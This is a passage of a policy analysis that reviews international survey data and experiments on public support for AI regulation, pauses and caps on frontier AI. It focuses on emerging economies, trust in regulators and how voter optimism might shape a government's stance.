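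The closest equivalent for emerging economies is a question in Google's survey that asked people to choose between advances in science and medicine and protecting industries through regulation. The difference in wording matters a lot. In the figures Stanford HAI reproduces from Google's survey, 46% of Britons and 44% of Americans chose regulation, compared with 78% and 71% in YouGov's. Medical progress is a much more attractive alternative than an unregulated industry, and protecting industries is a weaker reason for regulation than most people could think of themselves. Indian support for regulation, which was 54% in Google's survey, might therefore have been much higher in YouGov's, but there is no way to tell how much higher.

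### Trust in those who would regulate

People may reject a limit on AI that they would otherwise support if they distrust whoever would write and enforce it. In its 25-country survey, Pew asked people how much they trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The table shows the percentage with some or a lot of trust in each, as reported by Poushter and colleagues.

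| Country | Own country | European Union | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Kenya | 54 | 58 | 62 | 61 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

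People in emerging economies trust their own governments on AI about as much as people in high-income countries do. The median is 54% in the nine emerging economies and 55% in the 16 high-income countries. Trust is highest in India and Indonesia, but Brazilians and Argentines are among the least trusting.

In the same spring, Ipsos asked its online panels whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and found clearly more trust in emerging economies than in high-income countries. Stanford HAI gives medians of about 65% and 48%. The disagreement with Pew probably comes partly from who answered and partly from the wording, since Pew asked about the respondent's country and Ipsos about the government. Ipsos found more trust than Pew in Argentina (61% against 33%) but less in Germany (49% against 70%). In India, 89% of Pew's respondents expressed trust, including 71% who had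 a lot, while Ipsos found 65%. Pew's figure there may include a good deal of national pride.

Trust in foreign regulators differs by country income. In the median emerging economy, 50% trust the United States to regulate AI, compared with 35% in the median high-income country, excluding Americans' views of their own country. For China, the figures are 39% and about 22%. Trust in the European Union is lower in emerging economies (42%) than in high-income countries (54%). Nigerians and Kenyans trust all three foreign powers more than they trust their own country.

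These answers partly reflect what people think of each power in general. Poushter and colleagues found that people with a favorable view of China or the United States are more likely to trust it on AI, and a Kenyan who has never heard of AI can still have a view of China. A scandal or a trade dispute could therefore change how people in Nairobi feel about an AI agreement, even if AI itself hadn't changed.

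In 19 countries, Pew found that people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their own country to regulate it than those who were mainly concerned. The difference was 35 percentage points in Greece and 12 in Indonesia. Enthusiasts may be willing to accept limits from an authority they trust, or they may trust the authority because they expect it not to restrict AI. Pew's questions don't distinguish between these explanations, which have nearly opposite implications for support for a cap.

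Trust is a more obvious obstacle in the two countries that build most frontier AI. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least, so an agreement that relied on either government's word would start with little trust from the other country's public. As in other surveys, Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticize their own government.

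### Support for developing AI

A few pollsters have asked whether people support AI development in general. In October and November 2023, researchers at the University of Toronto surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* reports that 50% supported AI development. Feelings were most positive in China, India, Indonesia and Kenya, and most negative in France, the United States, Canada and Britain.

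This is fairly weak evidence that people in emerging economies would resist a limit. The survey is three years old, and in the average country 40% of respondents were using ChatGPT within a year of its launch, so the samples were probably more connected to the internet than the populations. Kenya's place near the top is also hard to reconcile with Pew's home interviews, which found more concern than excitement there. And people can support developing AI without opposing a slower pace.

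The Toronto researchers also found an example of how unstable such answers are. Technology companies were the most popular option when people chose who should regulate AI, but only 21% said yes when asked directly whether they trusted these companies to regulate themselves.

A more recent poll provides better evidence on what worries people. The London consultancy Public First surveyed over 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies, and published the results in June 2026. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it behind inflation, war and climate change but ahead of immigration, energy security and great-power rivalry. Common fears included job losses, misuse and losing control of advanced AI, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes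 control".

Many people raise loss of control, which matters because it is the main argument for a limit on frontier AI. Countries also divided in the familiar way on whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media does not break down the fear of losing control by country, so it is unclear whether Nigerians share it.

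In Public First's survey, clear majorities in 11 of the 15 countries also thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that majorities in the other four countries, the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam, still put the United States ahead.

These beliefs could raise or lower support for a limit. A Canadian who thinks China is ahead may fear that a pause would preserve its lead, or may welcome a cap that would bind China too. Respondents trusted their own country's AI models most, then Japan's, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country, so many people want national control over AI even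 where they are optimistic about it. The press accounts mention no question about slowing AI down.

### Slowing, pausing and banning

Pollsters in the United States have asked about a pause since an open letter called for one in March 2023. That April, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It told respondents that some technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause on certain AI research and that others disagreed. 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

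YouGov had asked about the same letter shortly before and found 58% to 61% in favor and 19% to 23% against, depending on the wording. One version mentioned more than a thousand signatories, which may have made the pause sound more respectable. Rethink Priorities suggests that it found less support because its wording was more neutral. But the YouGov version that included an opposing argument still found 60% in favor, so differences between the samples may also matter. Even in the Rethink Priorities survey, support was about twice as high as opposition.

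People who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose the pause. This is one of the few findings that directly link optimism to opposition to a limit. If the same link held in Nigeria or Indonesia, a pause would probably be less popular there than in the United States. But people who thought AI might cause human extinction within 50 years were more likely to support a pause, and in Google's survey this kind of fear was more common in emerging economies than in rich ones. The two effects would work against each other, and their sizes outside the United States are unknown.

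The strongest recent figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it has an interest in the answers. It surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Before asking about limits, it gave them short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI and asked about possible benefits and risks. 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The same share said superhuman AI should not be built until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never be built.

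The condition "until it is proven safe" makes these proposals easy to support, because hardly anyone wants unsafe technology. It also doesn't specify who would decide what counts as proof. A respondent might imagine a few months of testing, while the institute's critics might expect the condition never to be met.

The answers about expert-level AI are more informative because the institute reports the two kinds of limit separately. Of all respondents, 40% wanted development halted until such AI is proven safe and controllable, which is close to a pause, and 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, which is close to a cap. On these figures, many more Americans would accept a pause than a cap, though some who chose the conditional halt would presumably accept a cap if it were the only limit offered.

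At the other extreme, only 5% wanted advanced AI developed as quickly as possible. Even if the institute's wording inflated support for caution, a neutral pollster seems unlikely to find much enthusiasm for maximum speed. Other surveys support this. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, which surveyed another 2,000 American adults, found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems, though oversight need not stop anyone from building them. In June 2026, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reported that 79% of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group.

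American opinion is less settled than the large majorities suggest. Stanford HAI reports that when a university project asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, 41% said not far enough, 27% said too far, and about a third were unsure. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause have probably not thought about one before.

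As far as published accounts show, none of the multi-country surveys described here asked people in an emerging economy whether they would support a pause or a cap. A national pollster in India or Brazil may have done so, but there is no set of comparable results for several such countries. Claims that their citizens would support or oppose a cap are therefore inferred from other questions. Outside the United States, the closest result is YouGov's finding that majorities in Western countries prefer regulation even if it slows AI down.

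### An experiment on international agreements

Polls on a single proposal cannot show which part of it people like. To find out, political scientists often use a *conjoint experiment*, in which they show people pairs of proposals whose features vary at random and ask which they prefer.

Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, used this method to study international agreements on AI. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults online in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China. Each proposal had four features:

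| Feature | Possible values |
| --- | --- |
| Countries taking part, out of 195 | 40, 80, 120 or 160 |
| Who leads the writing | India and Brazil, the EU, China, the United States or the UN |
| Enforcement | None, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | User data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons or AI risks in general |

A respondent might have to choose between two international agreements. The first would protect user data, include 160 countries, and be written by the UN and enforced globally. The second would cover autonomous weapons, include 40 countries, and be written by the United States without enforcement. If she chooses the first, nobody can tell whether she did so because of the number of countries, the UN's role or something else.

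Across tens of thousands of choices, the other features balance out. Agreements of 160 countries are as likely as agreements of 40 to be written by the UN or to cover weapons, so the researchers can compare how often people choose each kind. If people choose 54% of the proposals with 160 countries and 46% of those with 40, the larger membership raised the chance of being chosen by 8 points. If a feature makes no difference, proposals with and without it are each chosen about 50% of the time.

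Gallego and colleagues found that broad participation had the strongest effect, with people preferring agreements that most countries join. People in all six countries preferred the UN to lead. They also strongly favored some form of enforcement over none. The conference slides presenting these results give no exact estimates, but the chart scales run only from about 40% to 55%, so no single feature came close to determining people's choices.

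People in the United States and China apparently prefer an agreement with many members to one among a few, which is encouraging for an agreement that includes countries behind the AI frontier. Leadership by India and Brazil was one option in the experiment, but people preferred leadership by the UN, so there is no sign that leadership by large emerging economies would be especially popular.

None of the proposals included a pause or a cap. An agreement on "AI risks in general" could contain one, but it could also consist only of safety tests and annual meetings. India was the only emerging economy behind the frontier in the experiment. Because people had to choose one proposal from each pair, someone who wanted no agreement would still appear to prefer the UN to the United States. People also rated each proposal separately, and those ratings showed considerable support overall, somewhat higher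 among young and highly educated people.

Gallego and colleagues found that people's fears did not match the agreements they chose. Respondents most often ranked autonomous weapons and job losses as their top concerns, but proposals to protect user data won the most support in the experiment. The researchers suggest that people may think international rules would work better for data. If so, people could fear losing control of AI and still reject a cap because they doubt that anyone could enforce it.

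### Safety or innovation

The other large conjoint experiment, by Lundgren and Tallberg, covers a wider range of emerging economies. After the question about regulation, each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether the government or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

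Across all seven countries, a proposal was 12 points more likely to be chosen if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. That was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The countries differed as follows:

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should develop the rules | National or international |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, Germany | Strong | Government | International |
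| United States | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker | Firms, by a little | International |
| South Africa | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Too small to be sure of | Government | National |

The preference for safety was weaker in each of the four emerging economies than in any of the three rich countries. This is better evidence of a real difference than most of the surveys on excitement, because people had to choose between two proposals and could not agree with everything. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth driven by technology. Still, people in every country leaned towards safety, and in China and India the preference becomes statistically significant without the survey weights, which make estimates much less precise, particularly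 for India.

Careless answers could also have made the Indian preference look weaker, since random choices pull every result towards 50%, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation. About 53% of Indian respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions, the highest share of any country. The test was hard, though, and the results changed little when Lundgren and Tallberg kept only people who passed it.

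India's result is almost the reverse of its result in Google's survey. But Google asked about protecting industries, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about protecting people from harm. Indians may want the government to protect jobs and businesses from AI without being especially worried about its safety. If so, a cap presented as protecting workers might appeal to them more than one presented as preventing catastrophe. However, a cap on frontier AI would do little about the AI that already threatens jobs.

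The last column of the table follows a country's position in AI rather than its income. People preferred international rules in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain, but not in China or the United States. People in countries behind the frontier may see international rules as a way to influence companies that their own governments can't control. Or people in smaller powers may simply like international cooperation more, and people who favored cooperation on global problems in general did prefer international rules for AI. With only seven countries, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

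People who see AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expect it to affect them badly, also preferred safety more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who have high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with people who have none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, which is large compared with the overall effect of 12 points. If officials and business leaders in Brasília or Delhi resemble this group, they may care less about safety than most of the public does.

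"Safety" in this experiment is a much broader goal than a cap. A rule that employers must test their hiring software for errors would strengthen people's safety against AI harms, and so would a treaty banning more powerful models. The experiment shows what people want rules to achieve, but it doesn't measure how much they would give up for it.

### Hearing about the costs

How much people would give up probably depends on what they hear about the costs. Gallego and Kuo tested this in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, in 2024 and in the same six countries as the study of international agreements. They gave people arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and ways to manage it without the government, then measured support for regulation in areas such as privacy, misinformation, security and job losses.

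All three kinds of argument could change support for regulation in most of the countries. In most policy areas, mentioning the costs of regulation reduced support the most. This suggests that polls that leave out the costs, as most do, overstate how much support would remain after a public debate.

YouGov's results limit this somewhat. Its question mentioned slower development, and between 55% and 78% of people in the countries shown above still chose regulation. But the alternative it offered, a less regulated industry, also had an obvious drawback. An opponent of a cap in Brazil or Indonesia could name harms that matter more to voters than slower development, such as lost growth or permanent dependence on the countries that reached the frontier first. A supporter could answer that people would keep the tools they already use. No experiment described here tests either argument.

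The two conjoint experiments also didn't test the argument that rivals would race ahead. Gallego and colleagues varied how many countries join an agreement, but not whether the United States and China are among them or whether inspectors could catch a country that cheats. In a more direct experiment, people in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would choose between two actual caps that differ in these ways, or no agreement. If the researchers told only a random half of respondents that existing chatbots would stay available, the difference in support between the halves would show how much opposition to a cap comes from the fear of losing those chatbots.

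## Arguments about how public optimism would affect a government's choice

Emerging economies lack comparable polls on a pause or a cap, so claims about how voters there would react rest on five main arguments. Several of these might apply to the same government.

### Optimism as an obstacle

The most familiar argument is that a government that backed a cap would lose support, and would lose the most where people are most optimistic about AI. Many people in emerging economies expect AI to make their country richer. According to this argument, they would see a cap as giving up some of that growth, and voters punish governments that do that.

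Optimism about AI in developing countries is well documented, and GZERO Media links it to expectations of growth and wider opportunity. Governments encourage this optimism. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes administrations from Nairobi to Jakarta testing AI as a practical tool for raising productivity and improving public services.

A cap would be harder to defend if it looked unfair as well as costly. The United States and China would accept it after building their best models, while other countries would promise never to build better ones. India has refused for decades to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five countries as nuclear powers, because it considers the treaty discriminatory. A similar complaint about AI would find support. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, asks for "policy space for innovation"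 and better access to computing power in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026). TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports a survey in which 77% of respondents wanted their country to build its own AI systems.

But whether a cap would preserve the leaders' advantage depends on its design. Suppose the best American model took 100 units of computing power to train and the best Indian model took 5, and a treaty set the limit at 100. Indian companies could then use twenty times as much computing power per training run, while American companies could not increase theirs, so the gap would narrow. The treaty would preserve the gap only if it also kept new developers well below the limit, for instance by rationing chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a limit on computing power that rises once a certain condition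 is met. Under such a treaty, countries behind the frontier would care a great deal about who decides when to raise the limit.

Leicht's argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* is close to the obstacle argument, but it rests on national interest rather than public opinion. By "middle powers" he means countries other than the United States and China that still have some influence. He thinks campaigners who want these countries to restrain American companies are asking them to use scarce leverage for a global good, and that the countries' overstretched governments will refuse.

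One reply, from the Nobel laureate economist Spence, is that emerging economies can use AI to advance their development without leading in building it. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, go further and treat spending on safety as a condition for lasting innovation. Leicht himself told 80,000 Hours that most countries without frontier models will, by default, get all of AI's risks and very few of its benefits. If he is right, a government could tell voters that an unlimited race threatens their prospects more than a cap does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question whether pausing goes against a state's self-interest.

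These replies may be correct and still not persuade voters, whose beliefs are what matter to the government. If the argument is right, then within Indonesia or Brazil, people who expect AI to help the economy should oppose a cap more than otherwise similar people who do not, which a poll could test. Rethink Priorities found a link of this kind among Americans, but no comparable result seems to exist for an emerging economy.

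### A comparison with climate policy

Two large surveys found more support for climate policy in poorer countries than in rich ones. Like limits on AI, climate policy would require people in poorer countries to accept costs, and perhaps slower growth, to prevent a global harm. If the hope of catching up makes people reject limits, support should have been lower in those countries.

Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated* presents the results of four questions that Andre and colleagues added to the 2021 and 2022 Gallup World Poll, which interviewed almost 130,000 randomly sampled people in 125 countries by telephone or face to face. When asked whether they would give 1% of household income every month to fight global warming, 69% said yes. The average was 62% in the richest fifth of countries and 78% in the poorest fifth. Worldwide, 89% wanted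 their government to do more.

The 16-point difference between rich and poor countries is less certain than the survey's size suggests. People answered yes or no, and people in many poorer countries are more likely to agree whatever the question, which could explain part of the difference. The answers do predict real donations to a climate charity, but the researchers showed this only among Americans.

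Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, asked about particular policies, some of them unpleasant. They surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries through online panels between March 2021 and March 2022. These are the percentages who supported each policy:

| | Green infrastructure program | Ban on combustion-engine cars | Carbon tax with cash transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
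| 12 high-income countries | 58 | 43 | 37 |
| 8 middle-income countries | 78 | 64 | 59 |
| India | 79 | 77 | 70 |
| Indonesia | 79 | 64 | 66 |
| Brazil | 76 | 60 | 47 |
| United States | 52 | 42 | 34 |
| Germany | 42 | 31 | 27 |

Support falls as the cost to households becomes more obvious, but even the carbon tax is more popular in the middle-income countries than in the rich ones. Only 35% of Brazilians supported a tax on fossil fuels when the question did not mention how the government would spend the money, so they were not simply agreeing with everything.

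In Brazil and Indonesia, between 76% and 78% of respondents also supported a complete ban on deforestation with strong sanctions. This may be the closest parallel to a cap, because it forbids outright an activity that earns money. Most respondents could easily support this ban, since few people on an urban online panel clear forests for a living. Most people in a country behind the frontier would be in a similar position under a cap, because they do not train frontier models.

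Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn that their samples in middle-income countries represent people who are online, who are more urban and better off than the rest of the population. They reweighted the answers to correct for this, but the results may still overstate support. Gallup avoided this problem by sampling randomly, and its figures show the same general pattern.

So wanting growth does not by itself make people reject costly limits. But AI could be different, partly because people in hot countries can already see the damage climate change does. In India, 77% of respondents thought climate change would affect their own lives, compared with 14% in Denmark. Few people have seen comparable harm from frontier AI, even though many Indians told Google's pollsters that they think a catastrophe is likely.

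Climate policies also offer substitutes for what they restrict. The most popular policy in the table involves building something, and a family that gives up a combustion-engine car may be able to switch to an electric one or take a bus. An AI cap by itself offers nothing in exchange. The closest equivalent would be a package that also gives countries accepting a cap cheap access to existing models or computing power. Support for a carbon tax depends a good deal on how the revenue is used. In the middle-income countries, support was 59% when the revenue went to everyone as equal cash transfers and about 75% when it paid for environmental infrastructure.

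Public support did not decide which climate commitments governments signed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets only for industrialized countries, because developing countries insisted on their right to grow their economies first. The surveys came more than 20 years later, so voters in the 1990s may have felt differently. Still, the history suggests that a claimed right to catch up economically can strongly influence negotiators even if most citizens would accept some sacrifice.

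### AI products and frontier models as different objects

One argument is that a government in a country whose AI companies are behind the frontier has little reason to fear that public enthusiasm for AI products would cause a backlash against a cap. The cap would leave in place the products people already like, and it would restrict foreign companies first.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a government with no frontier laboratory at home "cannot regulate at the point of model creation", but it can influence how companies deploy models. No domestic laboratory would lobby against a cap or lay off researchers because of it. However, the government's agreement to a cap may not restrain any developer at first.

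Some evidence suggests that people in poorer countries want modest things from AI. The technology site Stuff describes a study in which young people asked for cheaper data, connections that work, and tools that fit their culture and work in their language. Most dismissed the idea of "leapfrogging" stages of development as just talk. Companies could meet most of these wishes with existing models.

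Some organizations in these countries have also asked for strict limits. According to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, the alliance urged governments to discuss moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. But the alliance is mainly concerned with uses that violate human rights, and a coalition of campaigners may not represent the wider public.

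The strongest objection is that products and frontier models are hard to separate. Companies often build a powerful model first and then use it to train smaller ones, which is partly why a cheap chatbot today can do what only an expensive one could do two years ago. Stopping work at the frontier would eventually slow these improvements. A nurse in Lagos who is waiting for a chatbot that speaks good Yoruba could reasonably feel that a cap had made her worse off.

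How much she would lose depends on what the cap limits. If it limits only the computing power used in training, engineers can keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount, and they can collect more Yoruba text, which has little to do with the frontier. If it limits capability, developers could still release cheaper versions of today's models, but not better ones.

A blind test would help show whether public optimism about AI depends on access to frontier models. Researchers could give several hundred people in Lagos or Jakarta two chatbots, one based on the newest frontier model and one that would be legal under a proposed cap, without saying which is which. If people used both for a month and could hardly tell them apart in their own work, their optimism would not depend on frontier access in practice. If nearly everyone preferred the frontier model, opponents of a cap could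 easily make their case.

Local interests complicate the claim that a cap binds only foreigners. Many start-ups build their products on foreign models, and some countries hope to attract data centers. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) reports that Google plans a $15 billion complex in Visakhapatnam, India. If a cap reduced demand for data centers, landowners, construction firms and state politicians in India would have a reason to oppose it. Activists there have already marched under the banner "We cannot drink DATA", so other residents might welcome the cap.

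### Leaders' room to shape opinion

Leaders may also be able to shape public opinion about AI. People who trust their government and know little about a subject are likely to accept what it tells them. Pew found that Indians have very high trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, and that few have heard much about AI. An Indian prime minister could therefore present a cap either as protection from reckless foreign companies or as a plot to keep India poor, and much of the public would accept either account.

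In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that a political message changes someone's mind only if they both hear it and accept it. People who ignore politics rarely hear the message, and people who follow politics closely reject whatever conflicts with their firm views, so those in between often change the most. Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already like, and less often choose politicians for their policies.

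Zaller's account suggests that low public awareness lets leaders act without much opposition, rather than making people easier to persuade, as the argument assumes. Many of the Kenyans who told Pew they had heard nothing about AI would not hear a speech about frontier models either. Their president could probably sign a cap without upsetting them, but could not count on persuading them to support it.

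Leaders also compete with ordinary people to influence public opinion. In five survey experiments for *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that cues from ordinary people affected opinion at least as much as cues from politicians. In India, Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose sharply while the government was enthusiastically promoting it.

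Support for a leader's position may also be limited to the leader's own party. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who support the governing parties are more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted it to do so, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. A president's endorsement of a cap might therefore increase support for it among the president's own voters but reduce it among others.

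The climate experiments suggest that explaining a policy wins more support for it than warning about the problem. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues showed some respondents a video about the damage climate change would do in their country, and others a video about how three policies work and who would gain or lose. The first video made people more willing to sign a petition and donate money but hardly changed their support for policies. The second video raised support for policies. A government that wanted to win support for a cap on AI might therefore achieve little by warning of catastrophe, and would do better to explain how inspectors would enforce the cap and why people would still have their chatbots.

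Public opinion constrains some foreign policy decisions in democracies. In the 2020 paper *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what they told them about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when they read that the public favored it, and they expected serious political damage from going against the public. But few issues are as prominent as war, especially in Israel. A treaty on the computers used to train AI would normally attract far less attention, so public opinion should constrain governments less.

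Authoritarian governments also face constraints, though often from different people. Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many dictators answer to party officials, generals or other insiders who can remove them. In such a state, the views of a minister who owns shares in a data center company might matter more than those of a million chatbot users.

These governments may still worry about public opinion. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe used survey experiments to study how people in China judge their government's response to a crisis. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had first threatened to use force. They approved more of restraint when the government presented it as a step towards future success. Beijing could perhaps defend a pause in the same way, as time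 to build up its strength. A permanent cap seems harder to defend on those grounds.

The best objection to the latitude argument is that most leaders have already committed to promoting AI. Faizan (2026) complains that politicians across Africa, South Asia and Latin America promote AI as the ultimate cure for stagnant growth. Foreign governments reinforce the message. CSIS's *Is the Global South More Optimistic Than Prepared for AI?* treats optimism in emerging economies as a "golden opportunity" for American partnerships and exports. A president who had promised for three years that AI would rescue the economy would find it embarrassing to endorse a cap. In rich countries, by contrast, leaders are more enthusiastic about AI than their publics. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) calls their rhetoric about "unleashing" AI badly out of touch with many voters.

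An experiment could measure how much freedom leaders have to back a cap on AI. Pollsters would describe the same cap to everyone but tell a random half that the head of government supports it. If support rose sharply among the government's own voters and barely fell among the opposition's, the leader would have real freedom to act. If the gain and the loss cancelled out, the endorsement would mostly have divided opinion on AI along party lines.

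### An issue that few voters weigh

Most people vote based on prices, jobs, security or party loyalty. If hardly anyone votes based on AI treaties, a government would gain or lose few votes by backing a cap, however enthusiastic the public is about AI.

Many people in Public First's poll counted AI among their top concerns, but they could name several, and people may worry about an issue without basing their vote on it. For example, at least three-quarters of people in each of the 20 countries surveyed by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues said climate change was an important problem, but about a third neither supported nor opposed a typical climate policy.

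The electoral effect of backing a cap depends on how many people support or oppose it and how salient the issue is to them. A government's net gain in votes is the number of people who support the cap multiplied by the share of them who switch their vote to the government because of it, minus the number who oppose the cap multiplied by the share of them who desert the government over it.

| | Support the cap (%) | Oppose it (%) | Supporters who switch to the government (%) | Opponents who desert it (%) | Net change in vote (points) |
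| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly anyone cares | 25 | 60 | 2 | 2 | −0.7 |
| Both sides care | 25 | 60 | 10 | 10 | −3.5 |
| Only opponents care | 45 | 40 | 2 | 10 | −3.1 |
| Only supporters care | 25 | 60 | 10 | 2 | +1.3 |

In the first row, the government gains 2% of 25, or 0.5 points, and loses 2% of 60, or 1.2 points. Its net loss is only 0.7 points, even though opponents outnumber supporters by more than two to one. When both sides care five times as much, the net loss is five times as large.

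The other two rows show why an ordinary opinion poll can mislead a government. When only opponents care, the government loses about 3 points even though more people support the cap than oppose it. It gains votes when only supporters care, despite 60% of people opposing the cap. With 60% opposed and 25% in favor, the government neither gains nor loses votes if supporters are 2.4 times as likely to switch as opponents.

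The share of opponents who could desert the governing party also depends on how they voted last time. If people who are excited about AI mostly voted for that party, more of them could leave it. Pew found that enthusiasts tend to trust their own country on AI, which makes this plausible but doesn't show how they vote.

A government's choice also depends on what would happen if it refused to back a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It predicts that the two could attract nearly all other states, even reluctant ones, and mentions economic sanctions where stronger incentives are needed. If refusing led to sanctions that raised prices and the government lost 2 points as a result, it would do better to join and lose 0.7 points.

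Leicht disputes that AI is still a quiet issue. He thinks that regulating foreign developers works best when mid-level officials can negotiate out of public view, and that they no longer can because governments now see AI as economically and geopolitically important. But much of his argument concerns what officials care about, and voters may still be largely indifferent. If so, supporters of a cap could face the worst combination, because ministers would pay close attention to its drawbacks while few voters would reward them for accepting it.

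AI can also quickly become a more prominent issue once it affects the place where people live. GZERO Media reports that data centers have become an issue in American elections and that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on permits for large ones in July 2026. People near a data center can see the building and may worry about their electricity bills. A cap on training isn't tied to a particular place, so it would probably stay less prominent unless a disaster or a campaign changed that.

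Pollsters could measure how much AI matters to voters in Brazil or Nigeria by asking them to choose between imaginary candidates whose party and views on an AI cap, taxes and crime vary at random. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo used this method to compare security policy with other issues in Israel and the United States. If stating a candidate's view on the cap changed almost nobody's choice in the survey, that view would change even fewer votes in a real election, where many people would never hear of it.

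### Fear for jobs

The last argument reverses the first. Many people who hope that AI will help the economy also expect it to replace their jobs, as most of Ipsos's respondents in India and Thailand do. People who lose work to AI, or see their neighbors lose it, will want their government to protect them, so a government could win votes by imposing a cap.

US polling suggests that such anger can come before large job losses. According to GZERO Media, a Gallup survey found that excitement about AI among Americans aged 14 to 29 fell by 14 points in a year, to 22%, while anger rose by 9 points, to 31%. Yet employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by only 0.2% over the year to June 2026, compared with growth of 0.6% in the least exposed. If fear alone can change opinion this much, an Indian government can't assume that voters will stay optimistic until unemployment rises.

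But emerging economies may lose a smaller share of their jobs to AI. GZERO Media cites a World Bank study which found that generative AI threatens to automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and over 14% in advanced economies, because fewer people in poorer countries do office work. A backlash in emerging economies might therefore be smaller, or limited to cities, but it could still harm a government. Call-center workers and programmers are better organized and closer to journalists than farmers are, and a small group that cares intensely can outweigh a larger, less concerned one.

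Foreign ownership could make the anger worse. Leicht points out that if AI replaces workers in the United States, the US government can tax the AI companies and redistribute the money. In a country without leading AI companies, the income would move abroad, to companies that its government may be unable to tax. He thinks that countries that are important to the chip supply chain might then try to halt AI development, even if doing so greatly harmed them.

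The argument is weakest in assuming that people who want protection from AI will also want a cap. A halt to more powerful models would do little for a clerk whom a chatbot can already replace. Her union might ask for severance pay, a ban on certain uses, or a tax on foreign AI services, all of which would help her sooner. In North America, much of the opposition has focused on blocking data centers, which doesn't limit what companies may train elsewhere.

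Faizan notes that the Global South has not yet experienced large-scale local adoption of AI, so the argument has not had a proper test there. India's outsourcing industry would provide one if companies began to cut staff and blamed AI. Pollsters could then survey people in the affected cities over time and ask what they wanted done about it. If demand for compensation rose but support for a cap did not change, that would mean job fears increase support for other policies more than for limits on frontier AI.

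## What governments behind the frontier have said and done

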